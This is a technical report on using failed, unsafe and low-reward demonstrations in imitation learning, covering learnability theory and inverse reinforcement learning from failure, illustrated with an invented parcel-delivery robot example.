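# Learning what to avoid from failed and negative demonstrations

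## What counts as a negative demonstration

Imitation learning methods train a machine on recordings of a task instead of hand-written rules or a hand-written score. Most of these methods treat the recordings as examples to copy. A *negative demonstration* is recorded behaviour given to the learner as an example of what not to do. The log of a car crash can serve as one, and so can a chatbot reply that a user reported as toxic.

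Researchers have mostly thrown such recordings away. The 179-page survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) covers learning from failed demonstrations in about one page. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of data for robot learning, still describes most datasets as strongly biased toward successful runs, with failed ones often discarded or only coarsely labeled. Whether such recordings are worth keeping depends on how much they add to safe, successful demonstrations, which depends a good deal on what went wrong.

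This report uses one example throughout, with invented numbers. A wheeled robot carries parcels from a loading door to a reception desk. It can cut across a lobby whose floor is often wet, which takes 8 steps, or go around by a dry corridor, which takes 14. Operators have driven it by remote control many times, and their log contains mainly three kinds of run. In the safe runs, the robot took the corridor and delivered the parcel. In the runs that slipped, it crossed the lobby and skidded but still delivered the parcel. In the runs that missed, it stayed on dry floor but stopped a few metres short of the desk and delivered nothing.

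### Rewards, costs and policies

The usual model of a task like this is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. For the robot, a state includes its position, whether the floor under it is wet and whether it is skidding; the actions are to drive, to turn and to set down the parcel. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory* is one recorded sequence of states and actions, such as one run by the robot.

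The *reward* is a number given at each step that measures task success. Suppose the robot earns 20 for a delivery and loses 1 for every step. A lobby run then totals 12 and a corridor run 6. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected total. It usually applies a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, that shrinks later rewards more. Based on this reward alone, the robot should cross the lobby every time.

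Safety enters through a second number, the *cost*, which measures violation of a safety constraint. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost function c and a limit b, and admits only those policies whose expected discounted cost stays within the limit:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ b

The aim is then to find the remaining policy that earns the most reward. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) allows several cost functions with a limit on each, but the robot needs only one. Suppose a skid has a cost of 1, three in ten lobby crossings produce a skid, and the limit on expected cost is 0.1. Ignoring the discount, a policy that crosses with probability p has an expected cost of 0.3p, so p can be at most one third. The best permitted policy crosses on one trip in three and averages a reward of 8.

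A designer could use reward alone and subtract a penalty for each skid. A penalty under 20 would make crossing the better choice on every trip, and a penalty over 20 would make it the worse one, so the designer would have to know the right penalty in advance. The limit avoids that, but it applies to an average. A policy that crosses on one trip in three satisfies it and still skids on one trip in ten. People label single runs, which is a problem because a run with a skid in it doesn't prove that the policy behind it broke the constraint.

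Many of the methods in later sections work with the *visitation distribution*: how often, with later steps discounted, a policy visits each pair of state and action. In symbols,

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

where the factor 1 − γ makes the values sum to 1. A robot that always takes the corridor has a visitation of zero for every pair on the wet floor. The expected discounted cost of a policy equals the sum of d(s, a) · c(s, a) over all pairs, divided by 1 − γ. Moving the distribution away from costly pairs and lowering the cost are thus the same operation.

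In imitation learning, the learner isn't given a reward or cost and must derive a policy from trajectories. There are two main ways to do this, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, distinguish as reproducing how an expert acts and working out why. *Behaviour cloning* takes the first approach, using supervised learning to train a policy to predict the demonstrated action in each state. *Inverse reinforcement learning* takes the second, inferring a reward function from the demonstrated behaviour and then looking for a policy that earns high reward.

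*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), contrasts cloning with inverse reinforcement learning using the example of a robot that must drive across a city quickly. Cloning might teach the robot to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning might learn a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which also applies on roads the expert never drove. Each method has a persistent weakness. A cloned policy makes small errors that take it into states the demonstrations hardly cover, where it makes larger errors. With inverse reinforcement learning, many different reward functions can lead to the same best policy, so the demonstrations do not identify a single one.

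The last distinction is where the training data come from. An *online* learner collects new experience by acting in its environment during training. An *offline* learner uses a fixed dataset, with no new interaction. The delivery robot would have to skid on wet floors to learn about them online, so much of the work on unsafe behaviour is offline. However, an offline learner cannot test its guesses. Behaviour cloning naturally suits the offline setting, and inverse reinforcement learning has moved toward it. Of the five inverse reinforcement learning papers that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis review, the one from 2016 trains online and the four published since 2022 train offline.

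### Failed, unsafe and poor demonstrations

There are three kinds of negative demonstrations. In a *failed attempt*, the demonstrator tries to reach a goal but fails. An *unsafe demonstration* does the task well but violates a safety constraint. A *poor demonstration* receives little reward, whether or not it is unsafe. Scoring some of the robot's runs with the numbers above helps distinguish the three kinds.

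| Run | Total reward | Total cost | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, delivered | 6 | 0 | Safe |
| Lobby, skidded, delivered | 12 | 1 | Unsafe demonstration |
| Corridor, stopped short of the desk after 14 steps | −14 | 0 | Failed attempt |
| Circled near the loading door for 14 steps | −14 | 0 | Poor demonstration |
| Lobby, no skid, delivered | 12 | 0 | Safe, judged by its outcome |

The run that missed and the run that circled have identical scores, but they differ in intent. An operator was steering toward the desk in the run that missed, while the circling came from a policy that had barely begun to learn. A learner that treats both as low-reward data loses this difference, and with it most of what could be learned from the failed attempt. Grollman and Billard (2012), in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, argue that a person's failures are useful in three ways. They are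 examples of what not to do. They also indicate what the person thinks success looks like, so new attempts should explore nearby. Finally, the spread across several failures suggests how widely to explore. If the robot's operators stopped short on different sides of the desk, their misses together give a fair idea of where the desk is.

Grollman and Billard had in mind tasks that most people cannot do, such as riding a unicycle or flying a helicopter acrobatically. To get successful demonstrations, experimenters must pay an expert or learn the skill themselves, and they discard the failures along the way. Grollman and Billard's argument assumes that the demonstrator makes a real effort, and they limit it to failures that are not catastrophic.

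An unsafe demonstration shows the goal, because the run reached it, but not which parts of the route to avoid. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDICE*, and Burnwal and colleagues call such runs "non-preferred", which Burnwal and colleagues define as trajectories that achieve high returns but violate constraints. In the table, the run that skidded earned twice the reward of the safe run, so a learner that ranks runs by reward would put it near the top. A learner told to avoid the whole run would also avoid safe behavior, because the robot left the loading door and approached the desk just as it does in a safe run.

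*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) even treats such runs as something to follow. Its method takes two sets of demonstrations, one fast but possibly unsafe and the other safe but possibly slow. It searches for the policy closest to the fast runs that uses only state-action pairs found among the safe ones. The same recording can therefore be a negative demonstration for one method and a partial model for another. The label "negative" describes how a method uses the data and doesn't mean that everything in the recording is bad.

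Poor demonstrations vary widely in quality, and some may contain nothing worth keeping. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, motivate their work with unsafe lane changes and wrong medical diagnoses. In their simulated walking and running tasks, however, the "undesirable" set consists of ten runs drawn from random or medium-quality data, so "undesirable" there means low reward rather than unsafe. They also used behavioral cloning to train policies on large mixtures, each combining all the data from one source with 30 expert runs, and scored the policies on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 a reference expert. For a simulated cheetah, the mixture built on random data scored 2.3 and the one built on medium data scored 42.5. For a simulated ant, the medium mixture scored 91.2. The expert runs account for some of that, but a "bad" run from the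 medium data plainly contains a good deal of competent walking.

Results are easy to misread because papers use the same terms for different kinds of negative demonstrations. In Hoang and colleagues' comparison, their method far outperforms SafeDICE, which Jang and colleagues designed to avoid constraint violations. But the comparison used low-reward data, so it doesn't show which method would do better on runs that complete the task but violate a constraint.

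The last row of the table, a run that crosses the wet floor without skidding, is a problem for all of these definitions. It earns more reward than the safe run and has the same cost, and seven in ten crossings turn out this way. Anyone who sorts runs by outcome will count it as a good example, even though the operator made the same choice as in the runs that skidded.

### What a label covers

The most detailed label is a cost for every step. Standard methods for safe reinforcement learning on fixed datasets require these labels, which are hard to get. Burnwal and colleagues give the toxicity of a conversation and the safety constraints of surgical robotics as cases where people would struggle to assign a number to each step. Even for the delivery robot, it is debatable which step should get the cost, because the robot skids on the wet floor but the decision that led to the skid came earlier,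 at the turn into the lobby.

Some datasets record only roughly when a run went wrong. Annotators for *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark built from robot failures, mark the earliest video frame at which the failure may have begun and the frame by which it has certainly happened. They can also answer "uncertain". In *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked for more detail: whether the run failed, the frame that signals the coming failure, the subtask in which it began, its type and its cause.

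Labelling a whole trajectory once takes much less work but is less precise. In *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?*, Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata (2026) had a robot arm lift a cube under remote control and labelled 50 runs as successes and 50 as failures. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) uses the common shortcut of copying a run's label to every step, +1 for success and −1 for failure. This would give −1 to the delivery robot's faultless departure from the loading door as well as to its skid.

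Often only a few trajectories are labeled. Jang and colleagues, like Burnwal and colleagues, assume a small set of runs marked as unsafe and a large set of *unlabeled demonstrations*, recorded behaviour of mixed quality that nobody has marked as good or bad. The unlabeled set also contains unsafe runs, in a proportion the learner does not know (the mixing proportion), so the lack of a label does not mean a run is safe. Hoang and colleagues add a small set of good runs. In the walking and running tasks, they use one expert trajectory alongside the ten bad ones. For the delivery robot, having few labels could mean a log of a thousand runs in which the building manager has flagged a dozen skids.

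### Where the recordings come from

Some negative demonstrations were originally collected for another purpose. Jang and colleagues mention the black-box data of cars that had accidents and the toxic content that chatbot users report. Researchers can obtain such data easily, but it fits the definitions loosely. A car that crashed has usually not completed its trip, so its log records a failed attempt as well as an unsafe one. Running a red light, which Burnwal and colleagues give as an example, is much closer to a pure unsafe demonstration because the driver still arrives, and does so sooner. User reports are also a selective sample, since they include only what a user noticed and chose to report.

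Ordinary data collection is another source. Miyamoto and colleagues regard failures as unavoidable when people operate robots by hand, and the teleoperation dataset in *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* includes novice as well as expert operators, partly to capture typical failures. Robots also produce failures through their own trial and error. Part of the failure set in *WorldGuide* (2026) comes from running robot policies whose training had not yet converged. Many of these runs look almost exactly like successes until the gripper misses the object or lets go too early. Such near misses are probably more useful than wild flailing because they differ so little from a successful run.

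Researchers also stage failures. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) presents a dataset of ten household and industrial tasks, recorded by remote control, with several kinds of anomaly in each. Some anomalies are harmless, such as an unfamiliar object in the scene, to test whether a detector mistakes them for failures. Staging failures on real hardware is slow. According to *EgoRecovery* (2026), a study of how robots recover from mistakes, each episode requires setting up the failure, checking that it is valid, steering the robot through the correction, and resetting the equipment. For each task, the study used 50 recovery episodes recorded on the robot and 300 recorded by people doing the task with their own hands.

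Zeng and colleagues made the largest of these collections of real failures, with 5,202 runs on a two-armed robot, of which 4,545 failed. Human operators controlled the robot in 4,995 runs and a trained policy in the other 207. The overall failure rate of 87 percent, with most runs under human control, suggests that the operators often failed on purpose. If so, the recordings show what failure looks like, but they are weaker evidence about goals than the misses Grollman and Billard had in mind, because an operator who means to miss the desk may stop far from it.

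## What can be learned from good examples alone, and what needs bad ones

Recording failures on purpose is slow, so it matters whether safe runs could have taught the same thing. Since the 1960s, learning theorists have studied a simplified version of this question, in which a learner has to identify an unknown set from examples. The early work dealt with sets of grammatical sentences, but the question also applies to the set of places where a robot may drive. A *positive example* is an item in the set, such as a place the robot passed through safely, and a *negative example* is an item marked as outside it.

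### Gold's theorem

*Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) traces the subject to a 1967 paper by E. Mark Gold, who was partly interested in how children learn to speak. In Gold's model, a *language* is a set of strings. The learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is the target. Strings arrive one at a time, in any order and with any number of repeats, and after each one the learner names a candidate. The learner *identifies* the target *in the limit* if, after some finite number of strings, it names the right candidate and never changes its guess, whether or not it knows that it has succeeded.

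Gold compared two sources of strings. A *text* contains every string in the target and nothing else, so all its examples are positive. An *informant* lists every possible string, each labeled as inside or outside the target.

Some large classes of languages are easy to learn from text (positive examples alone), such as the class of all finite languages. The learner guesses the set of strings it has seen so far. Once every string in the target has appeared, the guess is right and stays right. Gold proved that adding a single infinite language to this class makes it impossible to learn from text.

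To see why, replace the strings with an endless series of floor tiles numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each possible rule permits either a finite set of tiles or all of them. Suppose a learner could identify every one of these rules from permitted tiles alone. An adversary shows it tile 1 repeatedly until it guesses that only tile 1 is permitted, which it must do eventually because that may be the true rule. The adversary then adds tile 2, and repeats tiles 1 and 2 until the learner guesses that exactly these two are permitted. It does the same with tile 3 and every later tile. The full sequence contains every tile, so it is a legitimate text for the rule that permits everything. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often and never settles on that rule, so any learner that succeeds on all the finite sets fails on the infinite one.

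With negative examples the task is easy. The learner guesses that every tile is permitted until it sees one labeled as forbidden, which rules out the infinite set. From then on it guesses exactly the tiles labeled as permitted so far, and this guess is correct once every permitted tile has appeared. A similar method works for any countable list of candidates. The learner names the first candidate that agrees with all the labels so far, and labels eventually contradict every wrong candidate listed before the target.

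Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, proves a more general version, for any infinite chain of ever larger languages together with their union, and corrects several common misreadings. The difficulty arises because the languages are nested. The complexity of grammar and the number of candidates, which some readers have blamed, don't matter. Even an infinite class of languages is trivial to learn if no two share a string, because the first string identifies the language. But if one candidate lies inside another, every positive example of the smaller one also fits the larger one. Positive examples can therefore refute a rule that permits too little, but only a negative example can refute a rule that permits too much. For the delivery robot, every safe corridor run fits both "stay out of the lobby" and "drive anywhere".

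### When good examples are enough

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which classes escape this problem. Her condition, as Lange and colleagues present it, is that each language L in the class has a *telltale*: a finite set T of strings from L such that no language L′ in the class satisfies

T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L

No candidate language contains every string in the telltale T and is also a proper subset of L. So once all the strings in T have appeared, a learner that guesses L cannot be guessing too large a language.

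The condition is necessary because a learner that identifies L must reach a point, after finitely many strings, where no further string from L changes its guess. If a smaller candidate contained all of those strings, the learner would stick with L even when the smaller candidate was the target. The condition is also sufficient if the learner has a procedure for listing the telltales. The learner can then guess the first candidate that contains every string seen so far and whose telltale strings listed so far have all appeared.

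In the class made up of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, the number 6 is a telltale for the multiples of 6. The members that contain 6 are the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and none of these is a proper subset of the multiples of 6. So the learner can guess the multiples of the smallest number it has seen. In the tile example, the rule that permits everything has no telltale, because any finite set of tiles is itself a candidate.

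Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) point out in *Language Generation in the Limit* that every finite list of candidates meets Angluin's condition. This seems to help the delivery robot, which might have only two rules to choose between. It can assume that the lobby is forbidden until it sees a safe lobby run. But no fixed number of corridor runs makes that assumption certain, because a lobby run may still come. The guarantee also depends on every permitted item eventually appearing in the text, and operators may never drive through some places where the robot is allowed.

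Linguists use the term *subset principle* for guessing the smallest rule that fits the data, a safeguard that seems sensible but limits what a learner can identify. Lange and colleagues describe a class that a computable learner can identify from text only if it sometimes guesses too large a language along the way. A learner that never guesses too large a language can therefore handle strictly fewer classes.

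Identification in the limit is a demanding goal, and a learner may not need it. In Leslie Valiant's *probably approximately correct* model, the examples come at random from some distribution, and the learner only has to be nearly right with high probability. The version relevant to safety is learning with *one-sided error*, where the learner may reject some good items but must never accept a bad one.

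Suppose a run is safe when the robot's speed and its load each stay within a fixed range. On a chart with speed on one axis and load on the other, the safe settings form a rectangle. The learner guesses the smallest upright rectangle around the safe settings it has seen. This guess always lies inside the true rectangle, so it never approves an unsafe setting. Its only mistakes are in the margins between its guess and the true edges. To bound these, mark off a strip along each of the four edges that holds a share ε/4 of the safe settings. If the sample has a point in every strip, the guess misses at most a share ε. A given strip stays empty after m examples with probability at most (1 − ε/4)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm/4). The chance that any of the four stays empty is therefore at most δ once

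m ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ)

With 176 safe runs and no unsafe ones, the learner misses at most a tenth of the safe settings, with 95 percent confidence.

Now suppose that speed and load trade off, so that a run is safe when some weighted sum of the two stays under a limit, and the weights are unknown. The safe settings then form a *halfspace*, the region on one side of a slanted line. Operators might drive as fast as seems prudent for each load, so that their settings lie along an arc bulging toward higher speeds and loads. For any new point on the arc, some slanted line separates it from all the points seen so far. The examples therefore fit a rule that forbids the new point, so a learner that must never approve an unsafe setting has to reject it, no matter how many safe runs it has seen. With both safe and unsafe examples, the learner can pick any line that separates them and will be approximately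 right after a moderate number of examples, though it may approve a few unsafe settings.

The overlap of two upright rectangles is another upright rectangle, so there is always a smallest one that contains all the safe demonstrations. The overlap of two halfspaces is usually a wedge, so there is usually no smallest halfspace. Safe demonstrations therefore teach a lot when the safety rule is a separate limit on each quantity, and much less when it is an unwritten trade-off between quantities.

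### Silence as evidence

An obvious reply to Gold is that learners can also use the absence of examples as evidence. Children learn their native language although adults rarely tell them which sentences are wrong, and one explanation is that they notice what they never hear. If a rule leads a learner to expect a certain kind of sentence and the learner never hears one, that is evidence against the rule. The delivery robot could learn from its log in the same way. If operators have driven hundreds of runs and never crossed the lobby, it's reasonable to suspect that the lobby is off limits.

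This does not refute the theorem. Johnson stresses that Gold's result covers every possible learner, including those that treat an item's absence as evidence against it, because the adversary can hold back a permitted item for as long as it likes. The reply instead assumes that examples are drawn at random, which makes an adversary's sequences, such as tile 1 a billion times in a row, so improbable that the learner can ignore them. Johnson similarly argues that the environments that would defeat every learner may be so odd that no child ever meets one, much as Gödel's incompleteness theorem has made no practical difference to building calculators.

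James Horning proved in 1969 that learners can identify *stochastic* context-free grammars, which attach probabilities to their rules, from positive examples. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* gives a general form of the argument, in which all strings are listed in a fixed order and each candidate language comes with known probabilities for its strings. For any n, a large enough sample will very probably contain every one of the first n strings that belongs to the target language, whichever of the first n candidates that is. The learner then assumes that any of those n strings it hasn't seen is not in the language, and names the first candidate that fits. With probability 1, it makes only finitely many mistakes. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) also describes an algorithm that, under fairly broad conditions, overcomes overgeneralization with probability 1 given enough data and computing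 time.

Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths put a number on silence with what they call the *size principle*. If n examples come independently and uniformly from the true set, then a candidate set h that contains them all has likelihood

1 / |h|ⁿ

where |h| is the number of items in h. Smaller sets gain on larger ones with every example. Suppose the robot's operators pick at random among the permitted routes, and that either the corridor alone is permitted or both the corridor and the lobby are. Each corridor run is twice as likely under the stricter rule. After ten corridor runs and no lobby runs, the evidence favours the stricter rule by 1,024 to 1. Even a learner that started out thinking the looser rule 100 times more likely would now favour the stricter one by about ten to one.

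All of that depends on how the runs were selected. Tenenbaum and Griffiths call it *strong sampling* when the examples are drawn from the true set. Under *weak sampling*, some other process picks the examples, and the learner only finds out whether each one belongs to that set. Every rule that fits the data then has the same likelihood, so ten corridor runs provide no evidence about the lobby.

People seem to take some account of how examples were generated. In *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, adults learning simple syntax used missing sentences as evidence only when the way the sentences were generated justified it. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people follow the size principle more often when strong sampling is explicit, but not consistently.

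Robot logs rarely come with such an explanation. The operators may keep to the corridor because their trainer did, and ten runs by one operator are not ten independent choices. Methods that infer constraints from safe demonstrations assume that the demonstrator would have taken any better route the rules allowed. Under that assumption, even one run down the longer corridor is evidence that the lobby is forbidden. If the assumption is wrong, the learner will forbid places that nobody had a reason to visit. A lobby run correctly marked as unsafe removes the need to guess the operators' motives.

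### Producing good behaviour and recognising bad behaviour

Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's adversary but only required the learner to *generate* from the target language, not to name it. From some point on, the learner must always produce strings that belong to the target and have not appeared yet. They proved that this is possible from positive examples for every countable list of infinite languages.

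A simplified version of one of their examples shows that a learner can generate from a target it cannot identify. The target is either the set of all integers or the set of all integers from some unknown starting number upward. No learner can identify it from positive examples. Whenever the learner names a starting number, the adversary can produce a lower one, and if the learner concludes that there is no lower limit, the adversary can stop going lower. But the learner can generate from the target just by naming a number larger than any it has seen.

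According to the summary in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), the general algorithm forms a sequence of candidates that all fit the examples, each contained in the ones before it. At step n, it generates from the last member of this sequence among the first n candidates. After enough examples, the target stays in the sequence, and every later member is contained in it. Whatever the learner generates is then valid, although the learner never finds out which candidate was the target. Generating from the first candidate that fits the examples doesn't work, because, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains, the learner gets stuck on that candidate if it is strictly larger than the target.

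The learner may lose breadth, generating from smaller and smaller parts of the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, where a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes that they left open whether any method could avoid this. Later work has found that generating with breadth is harder than plain generation, and in some cases as hard as identification.

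Positive examples are not enough when the task is to recognise bad output. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, treat the target K as the set of all true statements and a language model as the set G of statements it can produce. The model *hallucinates* if G contains anything outside K. A detector sees true statements one at a time and can check whether any given statement belongs to G or to any of the candidates for K. After finitely many steps, it must settle on the right answer to whether the model hallucinates. They prove that a detector can do this from true statements alone if and only if a learner can identify K from them, which is impossible for most collections of candidates.

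The proof builds a detector from an identifier by taking the identifier's current guess at K and searching an ever longer list of statements for one that is in G but outside the guess. It builds an identifier from a detector by treating each candidate language in turn as though it were the language model. The positive examples eventually eliminate the candidates that leave out part of K, and the detector eliminates those that include statements outside K. The first candidate to survive both tests is K.

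With negative examples, the detector is almost trivial. It receives every possible statement, labeled true or false, and reports a hallucination as soon as it finds a statement labeled false in G. This works for every countable class and doesn't use the list of candidates. In the integer example, no number of positive examples can settle whether a model that produces all integers is hallucinating, but a single integer labeled as outside the target shows that it is.

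Karbasi and colleagues also mistakenly give the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and so on as a class where detection from positive examples is impossible. Each of those sets has a telltale, so detection is possible by their own theorem. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, but the theorem's practical reach is less certain because the proof assumes that every false statement eventually gets a label. They take the result as support for training language models on human feedback, but people label only a tiny share of what a model could produce. They leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and whether it can work when some labels are wrong.

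A robot that copies corridor runs only has to generate safe runs. It can deliver parcels safely for years without learning whether the lobby is forbidden, though its trips will be longer. A monitor that flags unsafe runs by other robots has to detect violations, as does a planner that searches for the shortest route the rules allow. Both need to know where the permitted area ends.

### How much one run reveals

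In these theories every item has its own label, but a trajectory has one label for many states. A safe label therefore tells us more about individual states than an unsafe one. If the rule is that the robot must never enter an unsafe state, a safe run shows that every state in it is safe, while an unsafe run shows only that at least one of its states was unsafe.

The difference can be measured in bits. An outcome with probability q carries −log₂ q bits of information, so the answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit when both answers are equally likely. If a run passes through 20 different states, each unsafe with probability 0.05 independently of the others, the whole run is safe with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. A safe run therefore carries 1.48 bits about the states, while an unsafe run carries only 0.64.

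If the probability is 0.001 instead, a safe run carries 0.03 bits and an unsafe run 5.7. The two are equally informative at a probability of about 0.034, when half of all runs are safe. Safe runs are therefore more useful to record when hazards are more common than this, and unsafe runs when they are rarer. But rare hazards also produce few unsafe runs. At 0.001, only about one run in 50 is unsafe, and the average run carries 0.14 bits, compared with 0.94 at 0.05.

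These figures are for a learner that has seen no other runs. An unsafe run becomes much more useful once safe runs have shown that some of its states are safe. The table uses the same unsafe run, and each state is again unsafe with probability 0.05.

| States already cleared by safe runs | Chance that each remaining state is unsafe | Information in the unsafe run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0.08 | 0.64 bits |
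| 10 of 20 | 0.12 | 1.3 bits |
| 18 of 20 | 0.51 | 3.4 bits |
| 19 of 20 | 1 | 4.3 bits |

Safe runs make unsafe ones informative by narrowing down what might be unsafe. If safe runs clear none of the 20 suspects, the learner has little reason to avoid any one of them. If they clear 18, each of the remaining two is slightly more likely than not to be unsafe. In the delivery robot's case, a learner can compare the skidding run with the safe corridor runs, clear the stretches they share, and suspect the lobby.

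Patrick Winston built a learning program on much the same idea in his 1970 doctoral thesis at MIT. The program learned concepts such as "arch" from descriptions of toy blocks. Some of its examples were *near misses*, structures that fail to be an arch in only one or a few respects. Two upright blocks with a third lying across them make an arch, but not if the uprights touch. The program had already seen an arch that matched in every other way, so it could attribute the failure to the touching and add a rule against it. A heap of blocks isn't an arch either, but it differs from one in so many ways that the program could not have determined which of them mattered. For the robot, a near miss would be a run that follows the corridor except for one corner of the lobby, where it skids. Such a run locates the danger more precisely than a skid somewhere on a long diagonal across the wet floor.

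This calculation assumes that an unsafe state always causes a violation, but the wet floor in the lobby causes one on only three visits in ten. At that rate, one safe pass lowers the chance that a state is unsafe from 0.05 to just 0.036, and it takes 12 safe passes to bring it below 0.001. An unsafe run still proves that at least one of its states is unsafe, but narrowing down which one takes far more safe runs, and they have to pass through the suspected states repeatedly.

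## Inverse reinforcement learning that lowers the reward of failures

Inverse reinforcement learning can also compare skidding runs with safe ones, using averages over many runs. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) extended a standard method to infer a reward from two sets of runs, with successes to match and failures to differ from. The mathematics doesn't depend on why a run is in the second set, so that set can hold unsafe demonstrations as well as failed attempts, though the two have very different effects.

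### Matching the averages

The standard method is *maximum causal entropy* inverse reinforcement learning. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls it the most popular formulation in the field. A designer first chooses some *features*, numbers that describe what happens in a run. Suppose the delivery robot's features are whether the run reached the desk, whether it crossed wet floor, and whether it passed near a person. Each is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so its average over many runs is the share of runs with that event. The reward is a weighted sum of the features.

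A policy's expected reward is then the same weighted sum of its average features. If a policy has the same averages as the demonstrations, it gets the same expected reward as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. This holds only if the true reward depends only on these features.

Many policies can share the same averages. The method picks the most random of them, which avoids adding preferences that the demonstrations don't support. It measures randomness by the *causal entropy*

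H(π) = E[ −Σₜ ln π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

which is high when the policy spreads its choices over many actions. "Causal" means that each choice can depend only on what has happened so far. An earlier version used the entropy of whole trajectories, which also counts randomness in the environment. As Osa and colleagues explain, this could draw the policy toward places where outcomes are unpredictable. The lobby is such a place, since a crossing may or may not end in a skid.

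To find the reward weights, the learner starts with a guess, computes the policy that best balances reward and randomness, and works out that policy's average features. It then raises the weight on reaching the desk if the demonstrations reach it more often than the policy does, and lowers the weight on wet floor if they cross it less often. The learner repeats this until the policy's averages match those of the demonstrations. Working out the policy's averages requires the transition probabilities, so the designer needs a model of the building, including how often the robot skids.

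### Adding the failures

Let g be the average features of the successes and b those of the failures. Let μ(π) be the policy's average features when it starts where the successes started, and ν(π) its averages when it starts where the failures started. Shiarlis and colleagues' problem is to

maximise H(π) + v · z − (λ/2)‖v‖²

subject to μ(π) = g and ν(π) − b = z

The first constraint, as before, requires the policy to match the successes. The second defines z as the feature-by-feature gap between the policy and the failures. The term v · z is a bonus for making that gap large, where v is a vector of weights that the learner also chooses. The last term penalizes large v, with strength λ, because otherwise the learner could make the bonus arbitrarily large by inflating v. For any given gap, setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives z − λv = 0, so the best choice is v = z/λ.

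The learner ends up with two weight vectors: u, which comes from the successes, and v, which comes from the failures. It plans with their sum as the reward weights. Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the two update rules, which in this notation are

u ← u + α (g − μ(π))

v = (ν(π) − b) / λ

where α is a small step size. The success weights build up over many rounds, while the learner recalculates the failure weights from scratch each time. It also starts with a large λ and lowers it in stages to a fixed minimum. Early on, v is small and the successes dominate. Once the policy roughly fits them, the failures gain influence.

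Suppose that, partway through training, the robot's policy averages (0.9, 0.3, 0.5): it reaches the desk on 90 percent of runs, crosses wet floor on 30 percent and passes near a person on half. The building manager has flagged some runs as unsafe, and these average (0.9, 0.8, 0.5). The gap is (0, −0.5, 0), and with λ = 2 the failure weights are

v = (0, −0.25, 0)

Only the wet floor loses reward, because the flagged runs reached the desk and passed near people as often as the policy does.

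Fitting a reward to the failures alone and then flipping its sign is simpler, but it penalizes whatever the failures did, including the good parts. Suppose an untrained policy has average feature values of (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). The flagged runs exceed these by (0.8, 0.4, 0), so the first fitting step raises the first two weights in a 2:1 ratio. After the sign flip, the robot would lose twice as much reward for reaching the desk as for crossing wet floor.

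The size of the failure weights depends heavily on λ. If two routes are otherwise equal and outcomes are certain, a weight of −0.25 multiplies the odds of taking the wet one by e^(−0.25), or 0.78. If λ falls from 2 to 0.5 and the averages stay the same, the weight becomes −1 and multiplies the odds by 0.37.

### What the failures change

Shiarlis and colleagues tested the method on simulated and real-robot data and compared it with maximum causal entropy learning from the successes alone. Adding the failures made learning converge faster and generalise better, especially when there were few successful demonstrations.

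The constraints help explain why the gains take this form. If the failures start from the same places as the successes, μ(π) and ν(π) are equal. The first constraint then fixes the policy's averages at g, which fixes the gap at g − b. Every policy that satisfies the constraint gets the same bonus, so the failures have no effect on which one is best. A negative weight in v only reduces the contribution needed from u, so the failures can only speed up the search.

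Suppose the successes average (0.95, 0.1, 0.5), where the wet-floor share comes from crossings that happened not to skid. With a step size of 0.1, the first update lowers the success weight on wet floor by 0.02, while the failure weight is immediately −0.25. A learner that stops before fully matching the successes will therefore avoid the wet floor more if it has also been trained on the failures.

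The failures can change the final policy only if they start somewhere the successes didn't, so Pan and colleagues' version of the algorithm computes the two sets of averages from separate starting points. If all the safe runs left from the main loading door and some unsafe ones left from a side door, the first constraint doesn't directly limit what the robot does from the side door, so the failure term can push it away from the wet floor there. This probably explains part of the better generalisation, and the larger gain when there are few successes, which cover few starting points.

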